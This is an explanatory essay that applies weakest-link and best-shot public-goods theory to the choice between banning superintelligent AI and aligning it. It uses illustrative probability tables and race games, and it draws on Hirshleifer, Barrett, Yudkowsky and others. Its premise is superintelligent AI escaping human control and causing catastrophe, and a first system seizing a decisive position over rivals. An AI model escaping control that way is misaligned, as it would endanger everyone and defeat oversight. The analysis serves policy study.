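# Banning superintelligence and aligning it: weakest-link and best-shot efforts compared

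## Two routes to safety and the ways separate efforts combine

Superintelligent AI would far outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers fear that it could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Most proposals for avoiding this take one of two routes, a ban or alignment. A ban (or prevention) is an agreement or regime under which nobody builds superintelligent AI, for a set period or indefinitely. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that it does not act against people even when it could.

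The routes differ in what counts as success. A ban succeeds if nobody builds superintelligent AI during the whole period it covers. A ban that is breached in its eleventh year has failed, although the ten years of delay may have been worthwhile. Alignment succeeds, in the narrow sense, when a particular system does what its developers intend. This does not guarantee everyone's safety, because a rival may build another system and fail to align it, or the developers may intend something terrible. A system that faithfully serves an aspiring dictator is aligned under this definition. Anyone who argues that alignment is enough for safety therefore needs a further reason to think that one aligned system would protect people from unaligned ones.

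A capable actor is a company, state or group with the computing power, knowledge and money to build superintelligent AI, even if it has no wish to do so. Defection means building superintelligent AI while a ban is supposedly in force, whether or not the actor signed it. A state outside the treaty breaks no promise by building, but it undoes the ban as thoroughly as a signatory that cheats. The lead is the time between the leading developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it.

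### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and if nobody can shut anyone out from using it. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives star-gazing as an example. One viewer's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing away from another's, and if the sky gets darker for one of them it gets darker for the rest as well. Safety from superintelligent AI has the same two properties. If nobody builds it, or if the system that somebody does build is safe for the whole world, then countries that contributed nothing are as safe as the countries that did the work. (This creates a temptation to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.)

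How much of a public good does a community end up with, given what each member puts in? The traditional theory simply added the contributions together. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that this is only one possibility. Write X for the amount of the good available to everyone and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of the n members. Then there are at least three rules by which the contributions might combine:

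- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the total supply equals the smallest individual contribution
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the total supply equals the largest individual contribution

Hirshleifer's main illustration of the weakest link is a low-lying island named Anarchia, which Brooks retells, in order to criticise it, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest dyke, so that dyke sets the protection everyone gets. A chain works the same way if each member of the community is responsible for one link. Hirshleifer's best-shot rule applies when any one member's effort might secure a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a piece in the Federal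 Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine Econ Focus, gives a more concrete example, in which one successful interception of an asteroid protects everybody on Earth. The same piece illustrates the sum with cuts in greenhouse gases, since one country's cuts are not enough if the others go on polluting.

The rule determines whose effort is worth increasing. Suppose three members contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The sum rule gives 16, the weakest-link rule gives 2 and the best-shot rule gives 9. If the largest contributor adds one more unit, the sum rises to 17 and the best shot to 10, but the weakest link stays at 2. If the smallest contributor adds the unit instead, the sum is still 17, but the weakest link rises to 3 and the best shot stays at 9.

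Real cases need not sit at the extremes. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, gave a more general formula:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The contributions are ordered from smallest to largest, and each w is a weight. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. If w₁ is 1 and the others are 0, it gives the weakest link. Hirshleifer was interested in the range between those two, where the weights fall as the contributions get larger. With weights of 1, ½ and 0, for example, the contributions 2, 5 and 9 yield 4.5. The smallest contribution gets the most weight, but the middle one also counts. (If the last weight is 1 and the others are 0, the formula gives the best shot, which is outside the range he was discussing.) The general formula is useful for thinking about bans because it is an open question how close a ban is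 to a pure weakest link.

Brooks gives a reason for caution about the weakest-link rule. He imagines Anarchia as a square island with two inhabitants, each of whom owns half. An owner whose neighbour builds a low dyke can still protect himself by running a high one around his entire property, including the line down the middle of the island. On the standard account, he builds only along the coast and gains nothing from a high dyke, because the water comes in from his neighbour's side. Enclosing the whole property costs him half as much again as walling the coast alone, since he builds three units of length instead of two, but he no longer depends on his neighbour. The two owners can then have different levels of protection, which the weakest-link rule does not allow. Brooks also points out that building separately is wasteful, because the pair would pay for five lengths of wall instead of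 the four they would need if they cooperated on the coast.

The objection is serious, and it also applies to AI. A ban follows the weakest-link rule only if the countries that keep it cannot protect themselves from a system that somebody else builds. That depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to cause a given harm compared with those needed to prevent it. One defector hurts mainly itself and its immediate victims if defence is easy, but can harm every country if defence is hopeless.

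A dyke can have any height. Barrett's chapter distinguishes such continuous goods from binary ones, such as the eradication of a disease, which countries either supply or do not. Both routes to AI safety are close to binary, because an actor either refrains or builds, and a system is either aligned or not. If each x is either 1 or 0, the minimum is 1 only when every contribution is 1, and the maximum is 1 when at least one contribution is. The weakest link then means "everyone must succeed" and the best shot means "someone must succeed", and both rules can be expressed as probabilities in this form.

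### Barrett's types of global public good

No world government can tax or conscript anyone to supply a public good. States join treaties by choice, and Barrett's chapter gives several examples of the consequences. The United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and the treaty entered into force without it. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. China had no legal obligation to report it, because the International Health Regulations then in force required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. States would likewise be free to stay out of a ban on superintelligent AI, and some could perhaps hide what they were doing.

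Barrett argued that the difficulty of supplying a global public good varies with the kind of good it is, and he developed a sorting of such goods in his book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research group's blog, reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI. Four of his types matter for the present comparison. (A fifth, coordination, covers common standards such as those for measuring time, where countries only have to do the same thing as each other.)

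| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation | Yes |
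| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes |

The first three types correspond to Hirshleifer's maximum, minimum and sum. Barrett added mutual restraint, in which each country contributes by refraining from something. A ban most obviously belongs to this type, and Barrett's examples include bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research.

However, the term "mutual restraint" does not specify how much damage a single breach does. When one more state acquires nuclear weapons, non-proliferation gets weaker, but the world carries on. If one capable actor builds superintelligent AI and loses control of it, the restraint of all the others may protect no one, as in a weakest-link problem. A ban therefore resembles both types, because mutual restraint describes what each country has to do and weakest link describes how the separate results combine.

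The choice of label affects which tools are suitable. For mutual restraint, Barrett's tools are treaties, norms and customary law. Norms can achieve a good deal. AI Impacts recounts his analysis of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when a nuclear power was at war with a state that had none. For weakest-link goods, he lists consensus in bodies such as the World Health Assembly, UN Security Council resolutions, and customary law. In the 2006 chapter he suggests that a treaty may even be the wrong instrument for eradicating a disease, since eradication requires universal participation. If most countries joined a treaty on superintelligent AI, that would be a real achievement under mutual restraint, but it could still fall short under the weakest-link rule.

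Disease eradication is the closest of Barrett's cases to a ban, but the comparison makes an indefinite ban look easier than it would be, because eradication comes to an end. Barrett observes that the economics of eradicating polio depend entirely on whether countries can eventually stop vaccinating. Under an indefinite ban, countries would have to keep exercising restraint every year for as long as the computing power and the knowledge exist, and the number of capable actors may well grow over a decade.

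Alignment, by contrast, looks like a single-best-effort good. Barrett lists knowledge among such goods, and a method for aligning AI systems would be knowledge that one group could discover and others could use without depleting it. But the method would protect nobody until developers applied it, just as a vaccine protects nobody until doctors administer it. The claim that one success is enough must therefore hold for applying the method as well as discovering it.

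### The first applications to AI

An early version of that claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone's cooperation, so a single defector or a small group can wreck it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task.

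Yudkowsky had no hope for unanimous strategies. He thought majoritarian ones could work, but only with great effort over a long time and some luck, and he warned that history books focus on the movements that succeeded, though far more failed. He thought local strategies were the most plausible in ordinary circumstances. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is easier than bringing about global political change.

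Applying this to technology, he argued that halting one altogether tends to require unanimity, while Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably good for humanity, has to go right in only one place and at one time. (Friendly AI is a more demanding goal than alignment as defined above, since it also rules out an AI that faithfully serves a dictator.) In public-goods terms, he was describing a ban as a weakest link and alignment as a best shot. His majoritarian strategies fall in between. If contributions are ordered from smallest to largest, as in Hirshleifer's formula, the outcome depends on the first in the weakest-link case, the last in the best-shot case, and roughly the middle one when a majority is required.

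Yudkowsky attached two conditions to the claim about Friendly AI, and the claim is much weaker without them. The first is a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of capability can settle the outcome for everyone, including by stopping dangerous rivals. The second is that the careful builder must succeed before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

Together, these conditions describe a first-mover rule, which differs from the best-shot rule because the outcome depends only on the first developer to pass a threshold of capability, whether or not it is the most careful. Formally, X = x_f, where f is that developer. Suppose three developers would build with care levels of 2, 5 and 9. The best-shot rule gives 9 regardless of the order in which they finish. The first-mover rule gives 9 only if the most careful developer finishes first. If the least careful one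 does, it gives 2, the same as the weakest-link rule. This is why a developer's lead matters so much to the case for alignment. Care takes time, which is part of the alignment tax, meaning the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. A developer that leads by three months but needs six months for safety work has to choose between finishing first and finishing safely.

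The first-mover effect combines two assumptions, that a single unaligned system could cause a catastrophe no one else could stop and that a single aligned system could protect everyone. The weakest-link view of a ban depends on the first assumption, and the best-shot view of alignment depends on the second. The first could be true and the second false, since attack might be easier than defence. A ban would then still be a weakest-link effort, but so would alignment, because every developer who built a superintelligent system would have to align it. If neither assumption held, a ban could survive an occasional defector, and the world could survive an occasional failure of alignment.

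Eight years after Yudkowsky, AI Impacts came to a similar judgement about the technical side. Assuming that governments, not companies, lead the development of superintelligent AI, it classes the technical problem of making AI safe as a single best effort, but only "in isolation". It argues that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at the problem if they were not racing each other. They may well race, however, because each will suspect the others of wanting to capture the benefits for themselves, and a race encourages them to put speed ahead of safety. Refraining from capturing the benefits is a mutual-restraint good, though it differs from a ban because the countries still build superintelligent AI and only forgo taking its benefits for a part of humanity. Even so, alignment may need cooperation as a ban does, since the best shot may depend on restraint among the countries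 capable of taking it.

The most detailed matching of AI safety to these types dates from 2025. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, bring together sixteen authors from institutions that include the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University. They do not assign AI safety as a whole to any one type. They divide it up:

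- Standards for assessing safety are an aggregate effort. They need broad participation, as the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals did, partly so that developers cannot move their work to places with laxer rules.
- Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest link. Every jurisdiction where someone develops or deploys AI needs them, since unsafe development in any one location could endanger all the others.
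- Technical breakthroughs, for instance in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or in methods for making systems robust, are a single best shot. Here the authors favour concentrating resources on the key problems, provided that the solutions can then reach everyone.

The list has no entry for mutual restraint, so a ban has no obvious place in it. It does separate two tasks within alignment. Discovering how to build a safe system appears under the best shot, while making sure that nobody builds an unsafe one appears under the weakest link. Yudkowsky could treat the discovery as nearly the whole problem because he expected the first system to determine the outcome. For anyone who doubts this, the second task remains after the first is complete, and it closely resembles enforcing a ban.

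The paper divides the subject this way for a practical reason. If a part of safety is impossible without international coordination, concentrating on individual firms wastes time and money, and so does negotiating an international agreement about something a single organisation could do by itself. The paper also raises the concern that describing safety as everybody's responsibility might excuse the few companies and states that develop the most advanced AI. The best-shot view tends to do the opposite, since it places responsibility on the leading developers.

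Blomquist and colleagues describe a further complication, the "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced capabilities and safety research often produces them. Better tools for interpreting what goes on inside a model, for example, may improve oversight but also help people build more powerful and riskier applications. Testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easy to separate from capabilities, but Blomquist and colleagues list technical alignment research among the work that is not. A best-shot success in alignment helps the world most if the leader shares it, but sharing it could also teach other developers how to build stronger systems. Some of them might become capable actors as a result, and a ban would then have to restrain them too.

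## The odds of each route as formulas

Effort does not guarantee success. A state can inspect its laboratories thoroughly and still miss one, and a careful developer can still lose control of a system it builds. To compare the two routes, we therefore have to express the minimum and the maximum as probabilities.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian (2004), models computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. It writes the chance that a system works as P(F(x₁, x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are two people's efforts, F combines them, and P turns the result into a probability. F can be the sum, the minimum or the maximum. In Varian's example of a city under attack, the sum corresponds to the total work put into a single wall, the minimum to the wall's lowest point, and the maximum to the highest of several walls.

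Each person in the model gains a value v if the system works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. A self-interested person therefore chooses the effort x that maximises P(F)v − cx. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by working harder than the least willing member, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the system's reliability. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the person with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride. A larger group is more likely to include both someone unusually willing and someone unusually reluctant, so Varian concludes that adding people raises reliability under the sum rule and lowers it under the weakest-link rule.

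He also finds that if all the members are alike, reliability under the weakest-link rule does not depend on their number. A chain with more links should break more often, but here P is a single probability for the whole system, so once the efforts are fixed, one random draw decides whether it works. Under a ban, each capable actor may defect for its own reasons and at its own time, so the formula needs a separate probability for each actor.

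### How long a ban lasts

Let n be the number of capable actors and d the chance that any given one of them defects successfully in a given year. "Successfully" covers the whole sequence, in which the actor tries, enforcement fails to stop it, and it does build superintelligent AI. If an actor has a 5% chance of trying each year and one attempt in five succeeds, d is 1%. One actor leaves the ban intact for a year with probability 1 − d. If the actors' chances are independent, all n of them do so with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and the ban survives T years with probability

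(1 − d)^(nT)

The table uses a d of 1%. This figure is invented for illustration, as are all the other inputs in the calculations below.

| Capable actors | Chance that the ban lasts 10 years | Years until survival is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 69 |
| 5 | 61% | 14 |
| 10 | 37% | 7 |
| 20 | 13% | 3.4 |

With 20 actors and ten years, there are 200 occasions for something to go wrong, so even a yearly risk of 1% per actor becomes a large risk overall. Doubling the number of actors lowers the chance of survival as much as doubling the number of years. For small risks, that chance falls to 50% after roughly 0.7/(nd) years. For a 90% chance of lasting ten years, d can be at most about 0.2% with five actors. With 20 actors, it can be at most about 0.05%, or one successful defection per actor in 1,900 years.

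*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies a similar way of thinking to a much larger number of actors. The paper offers a two-parameter model of how long a technical civilisation lasts, and its concern is that technologies such as biotechnology may give thousands or millions of individuals a power to end civilisation that only a few people have had until now. In the formula for a ban, 5,000 actors are as dangerous as five if each has a thousandth of the risk, or 0.001% a year instead of 1%. A ban could survive a large number of capable actors, then, but only if each of them were extraordinarily unlikely to defect. (The formula also holds n constant. If n grows, one has to work out each year's chance separately and multiply them.)

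Actors will not all have the same d either. Suppose four have a yearly risk of 0.25% and a fifth has a risk of 4%. The average is still 1%, and the chance of lasting ten years is 60%, almost the same as before. Halving the fifth actor's risk raises this to 74%, while halving the risk of the other four raises it only to 63%. The riskiest actor deserves the most attention, but only because it has the most risk to remove. Cutting yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point helps nearly the same amount whichever actor it applies to, since small independent risks roughly add up. So a ban's outcome is weakest-link, because one defection ends it, but the benefits of preventing defection roughly add up across actors.

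None of this requires a malicious actor. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who each care only about the common good and can each take some far-reaching step alone. If every agent follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone. Suppose each actor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it can build superintelligent AI safely and ought to. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 23% with five actors and 64% with 20. So n has to include well-meaning actors that might wrongly decide to build, as well as hostile or reckless governments.

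### Three rules for alignment

Suppose there is no ban and five developers are each trying to build a superintelligent system. Each has a 40% chance of making its system safe, regardless of how the others do. If one safe system is enough, alignment fails only if all five developers fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If only the first system counts, the chance is 40%. If every system must be safe, the chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

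| Developers | Any success is enough | Only the first mover counts | All must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% | 0.01% |

The developers are equally competent in every column, so with five of them the difference between 92% and 1% comes entirely from the rule. Someone who is reassured by the number of companies working on safety is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the "any success" rule applies.

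The usual case for alignment is that one leading developer may be enough. This follows the first-mover rule rather than Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, so it does not belong in that column. A safe system is no use if it arrives two years after an unsafe one has taken control, so the relevant figure is 40%.

The difference is clearest when a careful developer finishes last. Suppose one of the five developers has a 95% chance of building a safe system but is always the slowest. Under the best-shot rule, including it raises the odds to more than 99%. Under the first-mover rule, the odds stay at 40% unless its work reaches the leader. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader receives its methods and uses them in time, and that they would raise the leader's chance of success to 80%. The overall odds are then 60%, halfway between 40% and 80%.

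The laggard's contribution therefore depends on whether it shares its safety methods and whether the leader uses them. Blomquist and colleagues expect that major AI powers may refuse to share safety advances they regard as strategic advantages. They suggest trusted intermediaries, or forms of disclosure that protect sensitive technical details but let others adopt the main methods. Even if the laggard is willing to share, the leader may not want to spend the time, because using somebody else's safety method can also carry an alignment tax.

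A figure of 40% for the first mover may also be too high, since the first developer to finish is not a random pick from the five. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety if that helps it win. Suppose that three cautious developers each have a 60% chance of building a safe system and two hasty ones each have 10%. The average is 40%, but if the hasty ones finish first four times out of five, the chance that the first system is safe is only 20%. The paper also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in developing the AI. The first-mover odds stay the same in the table only because every developer is given the same fixed chance. In a real race, they might fall as more developers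 join.

### Shared luck

These calculations treat each actor's success or failure as independent of the others'. That is doubtful for alignment, because developers read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and use similar training methods. A mistake that ruins one system may well be present in the others.

In the extreme case, all five developers succeed or fail together, so their chance of success is 40% under each of the three rules, the same as for one developer. Varian's identical members are as reliable in a large group as in a small one for the same reason. They all make the same effort, so the minimum equals the maximum, and the whole group succeeds or fails on a single chance.

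A less extreme case is more realistic. Alignment is equally hard for every developer, but nobody knows how hard. Suppose there is an even chance that the methods available at the time are basically sound or hopeless. If they are sound, each developer succeeds with probability 80%, and if they are hopeless, nobody succeeds. Any one developer still has a 40% chance. But the odds that at least one of five succeeds fall from 92% to 50%, and adding developers cannot raise them above 50%, because they all fail if the methods are hopeless. The odds that all five succeed rise from 1% to 16%. The first-mover figure stays at 40% because it depends on only one developer. Correlation therefore removes much of the apparent advantage of having many developers. It is also a reason to value a developer that tries a truly different method, provided that its results can reach the leader.

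Correlation has the opposite effect on a ban. If the actors all defect in the same year or not at all, with a chance of 1% a year, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting a decade whether there are five of them or 20. A ban can break only once, so it is more likely to last if any defections would fall in the same year than if they would be spread over many years. Uncertainty about d has a similar effect. Suppose d is either 0.1% or 1.9% for every actor, with even odds. The average is 1%, but a ban on 20 actors has a 42% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 13% when d is known to be 1%.

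In this second case, where d is uncertain, people can also learn from experience, because the ban's survival is evidence that the lower figure is the true one. In the example, the ban has a 53% chance of surviving its first five years, but once it has, its chance of surviving the next five is 80%. If d were fixed and known, a ban that had lasted five years would be no safer in its sixth year than in its first.

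The comparison holds the average risk constant, but some links between actors raise it, so links are not necessarily good for a ban. If one state suspects that a rival is secretly building superintelligent AI, it may start its own project in self-defence, and the rival may then do the same. A fall in the price of computing power could increase everyone's d at once. Either development could easily lower the ban's odds of success by more than the clustering raises them.

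### Weaker links and better shots

Hirshleifer's weighted sum dealt with cases between the plain sum and the weakest link. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a formula that covers the whole range from the weakest link to the best shot:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

G is the total supply, each g is a contribution, each β is a positive weight, and ρ determines how the contributions combine. If every weight is 1, G equals the sum of the contributions when ρ is 1, approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and approaches the largest as ρ rises towards infinity. Goods with ρ below 1 are called "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest contributors have the largest effect at the margin but the others still count. Goods with ρ above 1 are called "better-shot" goods, where the highest contributors have the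 largest effect.

Take the contributions 2, 5 and 9 and give each a weight of one third, so that G is a kind of average.

| ρ | Kind of good | G |
|---|---|---|
| Towards minus infinity | Weakest link | 2 |
| −1 | Weaker link | 3.7 |
| 1 | Sum (here the plain average) | 5.3 |
| 3 | Better shot | 6.6 |
| Towards infinity | Best shot | 9 |

A little extra effort from the smallest contributor does about 20 times as much good as the same effort from the largest when ρ is −1, and about a twentieth as much when ρ is 3.

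A ban would be easier to keep if it were a weaker-link good, but how much easier depends on ρ. For negative values, Cornes and Hartley set G to zero whenever any contribution is zero, so a ban could survive partial lapses but not one complete defection. For values between 0 and 1, a complete defection does only limited harm. If ρ is ½ and one of five equal actors contributes nothing, G is 64% of what it would be if all five contributed. Nuclear non-proliferation resembles this second case, and whether a ban on superintelligent AI would too depends on the offence-defence balance.

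Since each actor either builds or refrains, one can also ask how many defections the world could survive. Suppose one defector causes only local damage and a catastrophe takes two. With five actors and a d of 1%, the chance of getting through ten years safely rises from 61% to 92%. With 20 actors, it rises from 13% to 42%. Being able to survive one defection helps more than a large cut in d, so a defence that could contain one rogue system would make a ban much stronger.

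The odds of alignment depend on how many of the five developers must succeed. If each has an independent 40% chance, the odds are 92% if one success is enough, 66% if two are needed, 32% for three, 9% for four and 1% for all five. The odds therefore fall quickly from the best-shot figure of 92% if one safe system cannot protect the world alone and needs the support of a second or a third.

The remaining assumption is that d and the 40% stay the same however many actors there are. Cornes and Hartley give a reason to doubt it for weakest-link goods. Under the pure weakest-link rule, many common levels of effort are stable, because nobody gains by exceeding the others or wants to fall behind them. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of these levels, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this. They then examine goods that come progressively closer to the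 pure rule. In one version of their example, a person spends half his income on the public good when acting alone, a sixth in a group of five, and one twenty-first in a group of 20. When everyone is at the same level, a person who raises his own effort gets only a fraction of the improvement that a joint rise would bring, and the fraction shrinks as the group grows. If something similar happened under a ban, each actor would put less into keeping it as the number of actors rose, and the 13% for 20 actors would be too optimistic.

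The best-shot odds have the same weakness. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because people take less care when they know somebody else can do the job. If five developers each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If five more join and all ten relax until each has only a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 89%.

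## Who has reason to hold back and who has reason to go first

So far d, the yearly chance that a capable actor defects, has been an invented number. In practice it depends on what the actor expects to gain by building and what it expects the others to do. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no actor could do better by changing only its own. The weakest-link and best-shot rules have very different equilibria, and superintelligent AI fits neither rule neatly.

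### Matching the lowest, or leaving it to one

Cornes and Hartley noted that many shared levels of effort are stable under the weakest-link rule. If the lowest dyke elsewhere on Anarchia is four metres high, an inhabitant's best reply is to build to four metres, and if there is no dyke elsewhere, his best reply is to build none. The inhabitants all prefer the higher equilibria, and nobody gains by cheating once they reach one. The problem is trust, because someone who expects a neighbour to build low will build low too, which gives the neighbour a good reason to do so.

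Under the best-shot rule, the problem is instead that each country would rather let the other act. Suppose intercepting an asteroid is worth 10 to each of two countries and costs 4. A country that acts ends up with 6, and a country that lets the other act ends up with 10. In equilibrium, one country acts and the other free-rides. If they cannot agree on which one acts, each may decide at random. In the resulting equilibrium, each acts with probability 60%, so 16% of the time neither intercepts the asteroid.

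Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call cases like this the "curse of symmetry", because identical countries have no obvious way to choose which of them bears the burden. As a remedy, they propose an institution that sends each country a signal about what to do. The signal doesn't have to be enforced if each country does better by following it. The curse is weaker in AI because the developers are not identical and the leader is the natural candidate to act.

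Arce and Sandler also examine milder versions of both rules, and one of their results complicates the case for a ban. In their model, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units to a weaker-link good, and each unit subtracts 2 from the contributor's payoff. In the first example, seven of the nine possible combinations are equilibria, including the best one, in which both countries contribute 2. In the second example, a single unit from one country does more good by itself, and further units add less. Leaving aside random choices, the only equilibria are then those in which one country contributes 1 and the other nothing. The contributor's payoff is 1 and the free-rider's is 3, although each would get 4 if both contributed 2.

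A ban that can survive a defection is safer for any given d, as the earlier calculations showed. But Arce and Sandler's second example suggests that such a ban might raise d, because an actor has less reason to hold back if the restraint of others protects it fairly well even when it builds.

### When nobody knows what restraint costs the others

A state that fears its neighbours gives up more by staying out of superintelligent AI than a state with no enemies, and outsiders may not know how much more. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study a weakest-link good where each player knows his own cost but only the range of everyone else's. Their motivating example is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them in the country that guards them less well.

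A player in this model holds back some effort because another player probably has a higher cost and will do less, which would waste the extra effort. The others reason the same way, so everyone does less than they would like. Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient. In one family of examples, the expected supply in the best equilibrium is 1 minus the product of the number of players and their average cost. The table uses an average cost of 0.2 and compares this expected supply with what the same players would supply if they knew each other's costs.

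| Players | Expected supply, costs private | Expected supply, costs known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 |

The figures, including the good's disappearance at exactly five players, depend on the mathematical form used in the example. More generally, not knowing other people's costs does harm on top of the harm from high costs, and in this example the gap widens with each added player.

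Talking can close the gap, but only if the players can reveal enough. Barbieri and Malueg show that when players can reveal their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium and they do as well as if the costs had been public. When they can only report whether their situation is broadly favourable, perhaps because the details are secret, they cannot all be honest in equilibrium. Each player has a reason to sound keener than he is, because the others contribute more when they expect more from him. Governments negotiating a ban would probably be closer to the second situation, since all of them could announce support for restraint but few would disclose what their military planners expect superintelligent AI to be worth.

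### The prize for defecting

The pure weakest-link game leaves out the prize that an actor might win by defecting from a ban. An inhabitant who neglects his dyke saves only the price of some earth and is flooded, whereas an actor that defects from a ban may hope for enormous wealth or for military power that no rival can match. If it expects to keep that prize, it may want to build superintelligence even when it is certain that everybody else will hold back.

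A simple game shows when this happens. Two actors each choose whether to build. If neither does, both score 0. The first to build a safe superintelligent system gains 10, and the other loses 4 because it is at the winner's mercy. If the system is unsafe, both lose 90. If both try to build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system determines both scores. The scores, again invented, are averages over these possibilities.

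| Risk that the first system is catastrophic | Score for building alone | Score for holding back while the rival builds | Score if both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | −5.7 | 1.1 |
| 6% | 4.0 | −9.2 | −2.6 |
| 20% | −10.0 | −21.2 | −15.6 |
| 100% | −90.0 | −90.0 | −90.0 |

At a risk of 2%, neither actor wants a ban, since both prefer a race to mutual restraint. At 6% they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whether or not its rival does (4 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, −2.6 instead of −9.2 if it builds), yet both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Trust does not solve this, because an actor that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by building. Only an outside penalty or a binding promise can keep the ban in place.

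At 20%, building alone now scores −10, so an actor that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to build, it will still prefer to build, because most of the danger is there anyway and it might at least win. These are the two equilibria of a weakest-link game, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both build, and the problem is again whether each actor trusts the other to hold back.

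This is why people who think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone reject the claim that defection is always tempting. They argue that a builder who dies with everyone else has won nothing. They are right in the last row of the table, where an actor that is certain of catastrophe never gains by building and loses everything if its rival would have held back. At that level of risk, a ban needs no enforcement against anyone who understands the danger.

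Each actor decides whether to build based on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 6%. The optimist builds regardless. The pessimist foresees this and builds too, though it thinks the result is far worse than a ban. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. The people leading these projects are probably also more optimistic than most, because people who expect a project to kill them seldom start it or stay to lead it. Evidence of danger could therefore do as much for a ban as inspectors could, provided that it persuades the optimists and not just those who were already worried.

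Even when actors agree that the danger is serious, each must still trust the others to hold back, though less trust is needed as the risk rises. In the same game, an actor that puts the risk at 12% should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. At 20%, it needs to be at least 36% sure. In a larger group, it needs to be that sure that all its rivals will hold back. If the threshold stays at 36% and the others decide independently, an actor with four rivals must think each is 77% likely to hold back, and an actor with 19 rivals must think each is 95% likely to.

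The actors' incentives also depend on things other than belief. At a risk of 6%, cutting the winner's prize from 10 to 5 makes building alone a losing choice, which turns the dilemma into a matter of trust. A credible promise to share the benefits of a safe system, or a threat to confiscate them, might have this effect. Joining a race could also raise the risk for everyone. If the rival is building at a risk of 20% and a second project would raise that above about 26%, the actor does better to stay out.

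Progress on alignment can weaken a ban. If better methods cut the risk from 20% to 6%, any given decision to build is less dangerous, but two actors who would have kept a ban because they trusted each other now each have a reason to break it.

### Too many volunteers

The best-shot rule also misdescribes the incentives on the alignment side. With asteroid defense, the worry is that each country will wait for another to pay. Nobody becomes rich by intercepting an asteroid, but the first developer of superintelligent AI might become extremely rich, and that prospect attracts more developers than the world needs.

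Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and an attempt costs 10. With n equally matched developers, each expects to win 100/n, so entering is worthwhile until there are ten of them, though the world needs only one. If each attempt separately carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, ten attempts carry a 40% chance. Under the first-mover rule, only one system counts, and the extra developers add risk by making everyone hurry, which was the concern of Armstrong and colleagues.

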